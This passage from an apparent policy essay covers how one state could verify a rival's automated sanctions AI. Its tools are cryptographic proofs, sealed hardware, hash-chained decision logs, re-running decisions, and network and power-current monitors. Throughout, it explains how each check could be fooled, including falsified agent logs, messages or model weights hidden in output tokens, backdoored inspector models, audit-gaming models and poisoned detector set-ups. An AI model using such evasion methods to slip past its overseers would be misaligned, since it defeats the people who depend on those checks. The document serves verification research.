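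The description also treats "has a valid signature" as given. For each released measure above level 3, State A would also have to prove that the signature matches a key on the list. The proof can hide which key was used, so State B would not learn who approves State A's most serious operations.

All of this could be mathematically perfect and still leave out most of what State B wants to know:

- **Who holds the signing key.** If an official has left the key on a server, a script can sign every request within a millisecond.
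- **How State A graded the measure.** A cyber operation that enters the program as level 3 needs no signature.
- **Whether the program is installed.** State A could prove facts about one program and run another, or send some measures around it.
- **Whether the description matches the software.** The proof is about 30 states and the steps between them, and a programming error may add a step that the description lacks.
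- **Whether the official looked at the evidence.** A signature looks the same either way.

A government that wanted to cheat would therefore leave the program unchanged and give the key to a script. Inspectors could watch State A issue the keys on physical cards, but they could not track each card afterwards. The proof does rule out a flaw or deliberate gap in the program's logic, without showing State B any of the code.

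### Proofs about a large neural network

The proof works because the blocking program is small and the rule is exact. By contrast, a large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can write a formula that picks out every report describing a hospital. Proofs about neural networks usually make narrower claims. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the stage they certify: that a declared procedure and dataset produced the model, that a test score came from the declared model and test data, or that the model gave a particular answer to a particular input.

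Proofs for small models already take fairly little time. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) proved how far a mortgage-assessment model's approval rates differed between two groups across 32,768 real applications, without disclosing the model or the applicants' data. They split the applications into 32 batches and proved each in less than four seconds, or about two minutes in all. Proving a second statistic, which measured how well the model's predicted probabilities matched the outcomes, took about eight minutes.

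Proofs take far longer for large models. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, State A could prove a year's 10,000 decisions on one machine in about 104 days if each decision took one run of a model that size. If the model were ten times larger and each decision took 50 runs, State A would need about 143 such machines working all year.

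The proof shows that the committed model produced the decision, which helps State B identify the system in use, but not that the decision was allowed. If the model produced a decision to disable a hospital, State A could still give a valid proof that the decision came from the declared model.

### When a valid proof misleads

A company that proves its model's accuracy to an auditor while keeping the model secret can still mislead the auditor. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that if the company knows the test data before it has to commit to a model, it can build one that does well on those data and badly on other data. In one of their experiments, a model scored over 99 per cent on the auditor's data and under 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. The proof was valid, the company used exactly the model it had certified,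 and standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the test data did not expose the trick.

The researchers examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because the papers did not say when the company would see the test data or because they suggested using public data. They stress that the cryptography is sound. It proves a statement about one set of test data, but readers mistake this for a statement about how the model will behave in use.

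The main proposed remedy is to change the order of events. The company first commits to the model, the auditor then draws the test data at random, and the company makes the proof only after that. The joint test follows this order, because State A hands over the hash of its system before either side hands over any scenarios. State B would also need new scenarios for every inspection, since State A could train its next version on any it had already seen.

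The result is imprecise even with fresh data. Luck and colleagues calculate that, with 10,000 test cases, a passing model could have a true error rate up to four percentage points above the one the auditor asked for, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a worse model passes. Four points may be tolerable in a lending model, but in State A's system they would mean 400 more wrong decisions a year.

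Faulty data can make a proof misleading even when nobody is dishonest. Uddin and colleagues found that the software had read a placeholder code in the mortgage records as a real number, which distorted the statistic they were trying to prove. Similarly, if State A's software entered 00:00 wherever an approval time was missing, a proof that every approval came before its measure would succeed for almost all the measures that nobody had approved. The two states would have to agree on how to treat missing and impossible values before State A made any proof.

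### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a much faster way to get a trustworthy answer from secret data. The program runs in a sealed part of the chip that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and know which program ran. The chip then releases only the result.

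Uddin and colleagues compare the two approaches. Programs in a sealed part of a chip run at close to normal speed and don't have to be translated into a form suitable for proofs. But the outsider has to trust the hardware and its maker, whereas a zero-knowledge proof depends only on mathematical assumptions. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break the chip's protections.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them having to show its data to the others. An evaluator needs this privacy if its questions are as sensitive as the model, as they would be in a test of knowledge about biological weapons. State B's scenarios would need the same protection.

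Harack thinks companies and government institutes could use this approach at scale today. But the partners in the pilot had strong reasons to make it work, and none was a rival state trying to defeat it. Harack is much more cautious about state secrets. Industry designed confidential computing for commercial purposes, and he would not rely on current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

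The guarantee is weaker still against someone who physically controls the machine. They can open it, tamper with the hardware and take as long as they like. If they obtained the chip's secret key, they could sign a certificate for a program that never ran. State A would own the computers that run its system, so State B would be accepting certificates from a machine controlled by the party it suspects. Moving the machine to State B would only reverse the problem, because State B could then try to extract State A's secrets from it.

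Both states also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If State A were China and the chip came from an American company, Beijing might suspect a backdoor, and Washington would have the same worry about a chip from Huawei. An information barrier can use an old processor with a few thousand transistors, but Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip has 80 billion. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

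*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governments should not wait for hardware that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors use seals that a host can break but cannot easily repair unnoticed, and Ansari recommends a similar standard for AI chips. State B's inspectors could put the computer in a sealed case under a camera and examine the seal at each visit. If the seal were broken, State B would know to disregard the certificates issued since its last visit, although the break would not prove that State A had exceeded a limit.

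### A jointly secured data centre

If neither state trusts a machine in the other's building, they could put one in a building that they guard together. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure jointly, for calculations on data that none of them may see. State A and State B could use it like this:

1. While the system is in operation, State A regularly sends State B commitments to its records and software.
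2. For an inspection, State A brings the original files to the centre in encrypted form. The computers there compare them with the commitments, so State A cannot bring an improved version.
3. State B brings its tests, also encrypted, so State A cannot prepare for them.
4. A program that both sides have read applies the tests to the files and releases only the agreed answer.
5. The computers erase everything else.

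Harack points out that both sides can read the program down to the last byte and confirm that it stores and transmits nothing else, whereas nobody can make a human inspector forget what they saw.

Secret tests, however, require State A to let a test it has never seen run on its most sensitive files. State B could disguise a question about the system's triggers as a compliance test, for example by reporting a failure whenever the system ignores a transfer of half a million dollars. With 20 such answers it could find the trigger amount, as an inspector with unlimited queries could. Harack and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to show that a private test does only what its author claims, though they accept that these may never be perfect. State A could also insist on a single answer for the whole inspection, which would limit the leak to one "yes" or "no". State B would then not learn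 which limit the system had broken.

Nobody has built such a centre, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Harack and colleagues believe states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, but they list designing a centre that keeps data safe from every party as an unsolved research problem. They are much less hopeful about weapons and other mobile devices, so it helps that State A's system runs on computers in a fixed place.

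These researchers mostly consider agreements on the largest AI projects, which involve thousands of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that new monitoring features for AI chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread. State A and State B would not have to wait for the features to become widespread. A model with 70 billion weights fits in a single server, so their data centre could be one guarded room with a few machines. They could buy 20 servers from ordinary stock, choose two at random for the room and let each side dismantle half of the others.

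The centre would still have to be in some country, and in a crisis that country's government could send in soldiers. A neutral country would be the obvious choice. State A would also be wise to keep its files there only during inspections. The centre's greatest limitation is that it can check only what State A brings, so it would miss any measure that State A had left out of its records from the start.

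### An AI inspector

Even in a perfectly secure room, a fixed program can answer only exact questions. It can find a level 4 measure that lacks a signature, but it cannot judge whether State A should have graded a measure as level 4. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could make such judgements. It would read everything, report one answer and then be erased, so State B would benefit from an inspector with full access while State A disclosed almost nothing. They add that this depends on favourable developments in AI.

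The most obvious obstacle is finding an inspector model that both states trust. Neither would accept one trained by the other, because it could contain hidden triggers, which Goldwasser and colleagues showed could be practically impossible to find. If State A trained the model, it could make the inspector overlook a breach whenever the records contained a certain harmless-looking phrase. If State B trained it, it could make the inspector answer "no" whenever the files mentioned a certain intrusion, and so learn from a compliance report whether State A had detected that intrusion. A model from a neutral country would reduce these risks, but both states would want to know who had access to it during training.

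Honest mistakes by the inspector would also cause trouble. Suppose the inspector reads each of the year's 365 daily files and wrongly reports a breach in 1 per cent of them. If State A complied all year, it would face three or four false accusations on average, and its chance of getting through the year without one would be less than 3 per cent. State A could not easily defend itself against a one-word verdict, but a written explanation might disclose secrets and might not reflect how the model had reached its answer.

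Each state could instead supply its own inspector, and both would read the same files in the sealed room. If the inspectors made mistakes independently, they would both wrongly report a breach in the same file only about once in 27 years. However, models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. The states would also have to decide what to do when the inspectors disagreed. If a finding required both to report a breach, State A could block it by supplying an inspector that never reported one. If one report were enough, State B could supply an inspector that reported a breach in any file State B wanted opened.

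Limiting the AI inspectors to selecting files would avoid much of this. Staff from the neutral body would read the selected files in the room and decide. State B's inspector might be allowed to pick ten files a year and State A's none, with another ten chosen at random in case State B's inspector had missed something. An error by the AI would then take up an afternoon of the staff's reading time, and State A would face an accusation only if people had seen the evidence.

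## Recording decisions so that they can be checked later

Even in a perfectly secure room, neutral staff can read only the files that State A brings, so State B also needs some control over what State A records and when. The most detailed plan for such records comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to check that a person had ordered each attack by a remotely operated weapon, such as an armed drone.

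### The Gubrud-Altmann scheme

A drone that a person controls may look exactly like one that picks its own targets, because the difference lies in the software. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. As Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds, even a clean inspection would prove little, since the owner could upload a different version soon afterwards. A past attack, however, stays as it was whatever anyone installs later, so the scheme checks attacks after the fact:

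1. At the control station, a "black box" records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands, from just before the choice of target until shortly after the order to fire. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, who might carry them on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. A black box on the weapon records the launch or shot and its time.
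3. Each place also has a "glass box", whose hardware and software are open for everyone to examine. It computes a hash of the local record and stores it with the time. The hash and time from the control station together form a "use of force identifier".
4. Immediately after the attack, the station sends this identifier to the weapon's glass box. Its presence there shows that the two were in contact. The station's time must be earlier than the weapon's, because otherwise the order could not have caused the shot.
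5. The state keeps the full records. A treaty body collects only the hashes and times, either during periodic inspections or more often through a secure channel.
6. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the treaty body demands the originals of certain attacks, recomputes the hashes and examines whether a person gave the order.

The treaty body could check attacks chosen at random or challenge the state over suspicious ones, such as one that involved a reaction too fast for a human. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expected most inquiries to be about suspicious events, possibly with a quota of random checks.

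Altmann considers the extra cost negligible, because armed forces already record their remote attacks. But the scheme is still a concept, and he wants researchers to study systematically how a state might cheat. Gubrud and Altmann also concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. Software can now generate realistic video, which makes the film of the operator's hands weaker evidence than it was in 2013. But a state would still have to forge the film before the glass box computed the hash.

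### What State A would record

In the worked example, the desk where an official approves measures takes the place of the control station, and the computers that send orders to banks, customs posts and the cyber unit take the place of the weapon. Automatic measures have no operator, so the blocking program writes the first record for them. When it releases a measure, it also sends a hash of that record to the computer that carries the measure out. If that computer has carried out a measure without receiving a hash, the measure has bypassed the blocking program.

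A decision record might look like this:

| Field | Invented example | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hashes of the 14 reports the system read | Whether State A changed the evidence afterwards |
| Model version | Hash of the model, instructions, settings and blocking program | Whether the declared system made the decision |
| Proposed measure | Shut down one payment company's servers in State B | Whether the target is forbidden |
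| Severity grade | 4 | Whether the measure needed approval |
| Approval | Signature of official 7 at 14:02 | Whether a named official approved this measure |
| Time of release | 14:03 | Whether the approval came first, and how many automatic measures fall within 24 hours |
| Execution | Servers stopped responding at 14:05 | Whether the result matches what the official approved |

The inputs and model version would also help an inspector who wanted to re-run the decision.

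Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a similar list for AI agents in general. They leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording it, including the plans that the agent rejected. State A might want its own engineers to have the reasoning, but it has good grounds for withholding it from State B's inspectors, because the rejected plans would show what State A had considered doing.

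The approval needs to be specific. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent sends a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window. But the firm's policy requires an approval naming the recipient and the attachment, and the server that issues approvals has none for this email. The click doesn't show what the user agreed to. State A's official should likewise sign the exact measure, target and grade, because software could attach a signed "proceed" to anything.

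### How chained hashes expose changes

State A can link its records by including in each one the hash of the previous record, and give State B the latest hash. If State A later deletes record 4,127, the hash inside record 4,128 no longer matches the record before it. State A could recompute that hash and all the later ones, but the final hash would then differ from the one State B holds. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that without a copy outside State A's control, nobody could detect a complete rewrite.

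Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten places. Chaining alone exposed every deletion except that of the last entry, whose hash no later record contained, so it caught nine of the ten. It exposed none of the cases in which the operator kept two versions of the log, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the log with hashes on a public ledger exposed all the tampering.

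The nightly hash described earlier would give State A until midnight to alter its records undetected. If it sent State B a hash every ten minutes, it would have at most ten minutes. Suppose the system carries out a level 4 measure at 14:05 without approval. At 15:00 an official signs it, and an engineer backdates the signature to 14:02. State B already has the hash from 14:10, which will not match a record containing the new signature. State A should send the hashes on a fixed timetable, even when nothing has happened, so that State B cannot tell from them when the system is busy.

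An official might also sign a stack of blank approvals in advance. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) deal with a similar problem in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, which plans a sealed declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites. Inspectors give the state a random number to include in the declaration, which proves that the state produced its commitment after receiving the number. State B could likewise send State A a new number every morning for that day's approvals, so that officials could not sign them before that day.

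Philippe and colleagues also seal information in layers, so that a state can disclose part of an entry and keep the rest secret. State A could reveal a measure's grade, approval and times without showing the intelligence reports behind it.

Rivals may not trust the same hash method. Researchers have found two different files with the same code under SHA-1, an older method once widely used. If State A secretly knew how to do this with the agreed method, it could prepare two versions of a record and choose between them later. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining one method chosen by each side, so that the result is secure if either method is. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies this idea to American and Russian methods.

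### How many records to open

Once State A has committed to its 10,000 records, State B needs to know how many to check. The arithmetic is the same as for clean test results. If 1 per cent of the records are bad, checking about 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad record, because the chance that all 300 are good is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

Rare breaches take much more work to find. With ten bad records among the 10,000, inspectors would need to open about 2,600 for the same probability of finding at least one. With only one bad record, the chance of finding it equals the share of records they open, so they would need to open 9,500.

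A computer in the jointly secured data centre could apply exact rules to all 10,000 records. Sampling matters when a person has to judge something, such as whether State A graded a measure correctly. At 20 minutes a record, neutral staff would need 100 hours to review 300 records and almost 3,200 hours to review 9,500.

The staff could reduce the work by concentrating on the records most likely to hide a serious breach. Suppose the system took 150 measures at levels 4 and 5 during the year. The staff could read all of those records in 50 hours, but State A might have labelled some level 4 measures as level 3 to avoid approval. If there were 1,000 level 3 records and ten had the wrong grade, checking about 260 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. No single record would show a breach of the cap, so the staff would have to examine whole 24-hour periods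 to check that limit.

State A must not be able to predict which records the staff will open, and State B must not be able to steer a supposedly random choice towards State A's secrets. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using publicly available random numbers to choose which missile silos a state should show to be empty. The two states could use such numbers too, provided that State A committed to its records before the numbers were published. They would also need to agree in advance what happens if State A says it has lost a chosen record.

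A challenge is more efficient when State B already suspects something, but it also gives information away. If State B asks for the record of an intrusion on the night of 3 March, State A learns that State B noticed it. State B could hide which night it is interested in by asking for 30 nights at once, but State A would then have to open more of its records.

### Actions that nobody recorded

A hash shows that a record is unaltered, but not that State A recorded every action. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with the software that runs an AI agent and writes its log. They made one such program write false logs in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in half of them and invented a sentence in the other half. The program chained its own entries with hashes, and the chain passed the check every time.

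Logs can also omit actions when nobody intends to deceive. In the same study, an unmodified program called SWE-agent left some of the model's attempted actions out of its log in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the logs revealed the gaps. Careful reading did not reliably reveal changes to records either. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, panels of three people recognised 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the originals.

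The researchers did much better when they kept a second log outside the program. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Zhao proves that some independent evidence is necessary. Two years could be identical except that, in one, the system also attacked a hospital and State A left the attack out of its log. The log, signatures and hashes would be the same in both years, so anyone who reads only those must reach the same conclusion about both. They can therefore never soundly conclude that State A kept within its limits.

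A company can have another department keep the second log. State A's banks and customs service would also have records, and falsifying them all consistently would take many people, any of whom might reveal it. But these institutions all answer to the government that State B suspects, and State B is the only record-keeper that State A does not control.

State B could list every customs hold and asset freeze it has experienced, and State A would have to produce a matching record for each, covered by a hash that State B already held. State A would reveal little by opening the grade, approval and times of a measure that State B already knew about, so State B could check every measure on its list, not just a sample, and find even a single omission. It could also compare the recorded grade with the harm. If a "level 2" measure had closed a port for a week, State A would have to explain the grade.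 State B would need evidence for its list too, such as the bank's notice of each freeze, because it could otherwise invent measures to embarrass State A.

Matching works poorly for covert measures. If State B has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each covert intrusion and State A omits ten from its records, State B has an 89 per cent chance of noticing at least one of them. If State A omits only one, the chance is 20 per cent.

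A state that notices an intrusion also may not know who was behind it. In another of Zhao's examples, a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account, and it is impossible to tell which from the records. If State B finds an intruder in a port's network and State A has no matching record, State A may have hidden the operation or a third country may have carried it out.

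Evidence from the event itself can help show whether a system acted autonomously. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests judging this for drones from their reaction speed, their number and any wreckage. If State A's system froze 60 accounts within ten minutes of a suspicious transfer, an official is unlikely to have read 60 files in that time. But an official could have approved the whole list the week before, just as someone can program a drone's route in advance. Kallenborn does not expect drone forensics to solve the problem alone, partly because military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Evidence from a cyber tool could also be lost, because the tool can delete itself.

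State B will also miss many measures against third states. Suppose State A's system freezes a bank in State C that handles payments for companies in State B. State A could record this as a measure against State C, which the cap does not cover, or not record it at all. State B would need State C's help to check, and State C might be an ally of State A. State A could reasonably refuse to open all its records on State C, because they would reveal its dealings with another government.

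### Evidence that an official really decided

Even when a signature is valid, the signer may not have reviewed the case. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Each rejection was recorded as a doctor's decision, but the company's system let doctors reject requests without opening the patient's file. One doctor rejected about 60,000 in a month, which would have taken her 20 hours at that average.

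State B can look for the same pattern in State A's approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends examining how long each approval took, how often the person changed or refused a proposal, and whether the screen showed the consequences. Suppose one official approves 180 measures a year, takes a median of nine minutes and refuses one proposal in ten. If another approves 900, takes a median of eight seconds and refuses none, the second official is almost certainly not reading the evidence.

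*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that do not rise when proposals become more complicated. Either could mean that the reviewer's attention is fading.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are careless, because the proposals may be good. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests, but adds that most of these are probably for safe, routine commands. According to the website Hyrax, users reject 39 per cent of the agent's broader plans, which suggests that they read those more carefully. Hyrax also describes a test in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent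 after 50 or more requests. Hyrax's account is second-hand, and Anthropic was using its data to argue for fewer human approvals.

If the effect is real, State B should be careful about demanding more approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical reviewers, one who receives five requests and reads them all, and another who receives hundreds and approves a malicious action out of habit. Extending the approval rule from level 4 down to level 2 could leave officials too tired to examine the level 5 measures that State B fears most. A daily limit on approvals per official might protect State B better.

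Planted errors give stronger evidence than timing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes mixing harmless but wrong proposals into a reviewer's normal work and blocking them before they take effect. Neutral staff could give each of State A's officials 20 proposals a year with an obvious flaw, such as a hospital among the targets. An official who normally caught half of them would have about a one in a million chance of missing all 20. But if the block failed, the test could cause an attack on a hospital, so the planted proposals should name invented sites.

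Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. State A's official could read the reports, then choose and record a measure and a grade before opening the proposal. This would be too slow for thousands of decisions but feasible for 150.

All these signs expose carelessness better than deception. Mitchell and colleagues point to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If State A knew that inspectors looked at review times and refusals, it could write a script that waited between five and fifteen minutes and refused one proposal in ten. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, provided nobody on State A's side knows which errors were planted. The checks also create a record of how individual officials work, which their employer could misuse and State B could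 use to find the weakest official. The neutral staff should therefore keep the individual figures to themselves and tell State B only whether the approvals met an agreed standard.

### How long to wait

Altmann's delay of months to about a year would let the details of a battle go out of date, but State A's secrets expire at different rates. Details of a customs hold may be out of date after a few weeks, while a source inside State B's finance ministry could remain useful for ten years. Because State A can seal the parts of a record separately, it could open the grade, approval and times after 30 days and keep the intelligence reports closed for much longer. Neutral staff might still need to read some reports earlier to judge whether a grade was fair, in which case State A would have to trust them with secrets that are still sensitive.

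A long delay also gives State A time to withdraw from the agreement. With a one-year wait, it could start breaking the limits in January and withdraw in December, before State B had seen any of the year's records. State B could use the hashes to prove that the records existed, but it could not read the records themselves. A shorter delay reduces this risk, so State B should press hardest for early access to the approvals and times.

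Later proof can still discourage violations by a government that expects to need the agreement next year, and it can help settle a claim for compensation. It is little help in a crisis such as the ten-minute fault, because a record that arrives a year later cannot undo retaliation.

The two states could agree to open records early in such emergencies. When State A's duty officer calls to explain the malfunction, neutral staff could open that hour's records and compare them with the hashes State B already holds. Within perhaps an hour, they could confirm that the false reports reached the system before the freezes began and that no official approved the measures. This would make the officer's explanation more believable, because State A could not have invented it after the attack. But State A could still have prepared it beforehand by feeding its own system false reports and letting it act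 on them.

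## Checking that the declared system is the one in use, and the only one

Opening records early helps only if they come from the system that froze the accounts. State B therefore needs evidence that the recorded decisions came from the declared model and that no undeclared system takes the same measures.

Researchers have tested tools for checking the declared model on real chips. Finding an undeclared system is much harder.

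### Re-running a past decision

An inspector can check where a recorded decision came from by repeating it. Suppose the inspector picks an account freeze from 3 March. State A brings the model and the reports the system read that day to the jointly secured data centre. A trusted machine there runs the model on those reports and compares the output with the recorded decision.

Two honest runs of the same system on the same input can give slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip does many additions in parallel, and their order depends on the chip, the software and how many inputs the chip handles at once. An inspector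 who cannot predict the order has to accept an approximate match, and a dishonest host could use that tolerance to run altered software or hide messages in the small differences.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of these differences are predictable. An inspector can reproduce every digit if the host has recorded:

1. the type of chip;
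2. the model's exact weights, in the number format in which it runs;
3. how the host divided the work among several chips;
4. the version of every piece of software involved;
5. how many inputs the chips processed together at each step.

Cankaya ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on Nvidia chips with ordinary software, mostly on texts of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments). When the five conditions stayed the same, repeated runs gave identical numbers, even on different cards of the same type at different hosting companies. Some models with weights stored as whole numbers were exceptions, because their software let parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

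Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so State B would not have to trust an AI chip that it cannot inspect. In one test on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers compared. The program is slow, but State A's system makes few decisions. Cankaya estimates that about 30 server processors could repeat 3,200 runs of a large model in a day. At that rate, they could repeat all 10,000 of State A's decisions in just over three days if each decision took one run of 6,000 tokens.

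The study covers only running models on Nvidia chips, not training them. The imitation program does not yet handle the "mixture of experts" design that most leading models use, although such models did give identical results when Cankaya repeated runs on real chips.

An exact match shows that the declared model gives this answer to these reports, but not that State A used the model to make its decision. State A could let another system choose a measure and then edit the reports until the declared model proposed the same one. To rule this out, State A would have to send State B a hash of each report on arrival, before any system had read it.

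State A could also exploit chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, using a starting number called a seed, and Baker and colleagues note that the host must record the seed so that others can repeat the run. Suppose the system gives a serious cyber operation the lower grade of 3 in only one run out of 20. If State A tries 50 seeds, it has a 92 per cent chance of getting that grade at least once, and it can then record only that run. The two states should therefore generate the seed together, each contributing a random number that it committed to beforehand.

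### Recording everything that leaves the room

Nobody can re-run a decision that State A left out of its records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would leave State B with a trace of every message. In State A's case it would work like this:

1. Every cable between the computer room and the outside world passes through the device.
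2. The device overwrites the parts of each message's address label that a sender can choose freely, because State A could hide a code there. It uses random numbers that both states helped to generate.
3. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a signal.
4. It computes hashes of the messages' contents and sends only the hashes to State B.
5. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives State A a copy of everything State B receives. State A can then confirm that nothing but hashes has left.

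State B can later pick any hash and demand the original message, which State A brings to the secure data centre. If the system ordered a bank to freeze an account and State A deleted the record, State B would still hold a hash that State A could not explain without producing the order.

Each state checks the other's components by monitoring their output, so the states don't need a processor that both trust. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design depends on the room having no other connection, such as a hidden radio or a signal sent along the power line, and it does not address computers in other buildings.

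Some information could still escape inside the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token if inspectors can reproduce answers only approximately. At that rate, a host could use a cluster of 200,000 chips to smuggle out a very large model in under three days.

State A's system writes far less, but a leaked order is also much shorter than a leaked model. If the system writes 2,000 tokens for each of its 27 daily decisions, the leak comes to 5,400 bits a day, enough for about 80 account numbers of 20 digits. A second program in the same room could use the leak to send an accomplice outside a list of accounts to freeze. Exact re-running would remove most of the leak, so State B would want both methods.

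### Measuring the current

A chip's work can be checked through its electricity use, without relying on the host's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a measuring coil to a power supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and took about 200,000 readings a second. The recordings cover 23.4 hours of the chip working with a small language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The forbidden work was training, which Kimpson disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with declared work or running both at once.

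The detector learned only from recordings of the declared work and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training. In continuous monitoring it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. The true rate could be as high as six false alarms an hour while the chip is generating text.

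The detector's accuracy depended on the recordings used to set it up. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector sounded the alarm during 99.97 per cent of idle time, which any inspector would notice. When idle time was missing from the recordings used to teach the detector but present in those used to set its alarm level, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. A dishonest host could cause a similar silent failure by adding training to the recordings used to set the alarm level. Adding just 90 seconds made the detector miss one type of hidden training completely.

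Kimpson concludes that inspectors must make sure no training happens during the set-up recordings, and must later test the detector with forbidden work that closely resembles what a cheat would run. The recordings should also cover several days, because a detector set up on a few minutes of one day's work flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

The experiment doesn't directly answer State B's question, because State A's hidden work would probably be more decisions by a similar model. Those might look just like the declared decisions, and Kimpson did not test that. But idle time looked very different from generating text, and State A's system would be idle for most of the day. If each decision takes two minutes, 27 decisions take 54 minutes. A current meter might therefore reveal a 28th burst of activity with no matching record, even if nobody could tell what the chip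 was doing.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, and traffic recording and current measurement belong to two of them. Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to be enough to verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it could expose a breach | Readiness, in the view of Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs a record of what it ran | Some features exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
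| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Suitable devices still have to be designed or found, and the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power use or other readings show more work than the host declared | Technical problems remain unsolved, and nobody has built the secure centres to analyse the readings |
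| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report a violation | Could start soon, but success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Employees contradict each other or let something slip | Could start soon, but success depends on how well employees lie |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages or hacking reveal a violation | Already exists, but its effectiveness is unclear and other countries cannot easily check the findings |

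The three layers that rely on people could therefore provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The 2026 studies do not change that judgement much, because they offer one design for recording traffic, which has not been built, and one test of measuring electrical current on a single chip.

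The layers are meant for thousands of chips running for months, so State A's small system is cheaper to check in some ways. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. At that price, replacing the eight chips in a typical AI server would cost $240,000, and State A could easily afford a sensor for each chip.

The small scale is a serious disadvantage when State B is looking for an undeclared system. Baker and colleagues warn that small operations could hide within the sensors' margin of error, and that they need too few people for the personnel layers to be reliable. Chip features and network taps might still work at that scale, but only on machines that have them, and State A would not fit them to a server it was hiding.

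Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting deployed models, with similarly discouraging results. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Looking for one server in a whole country

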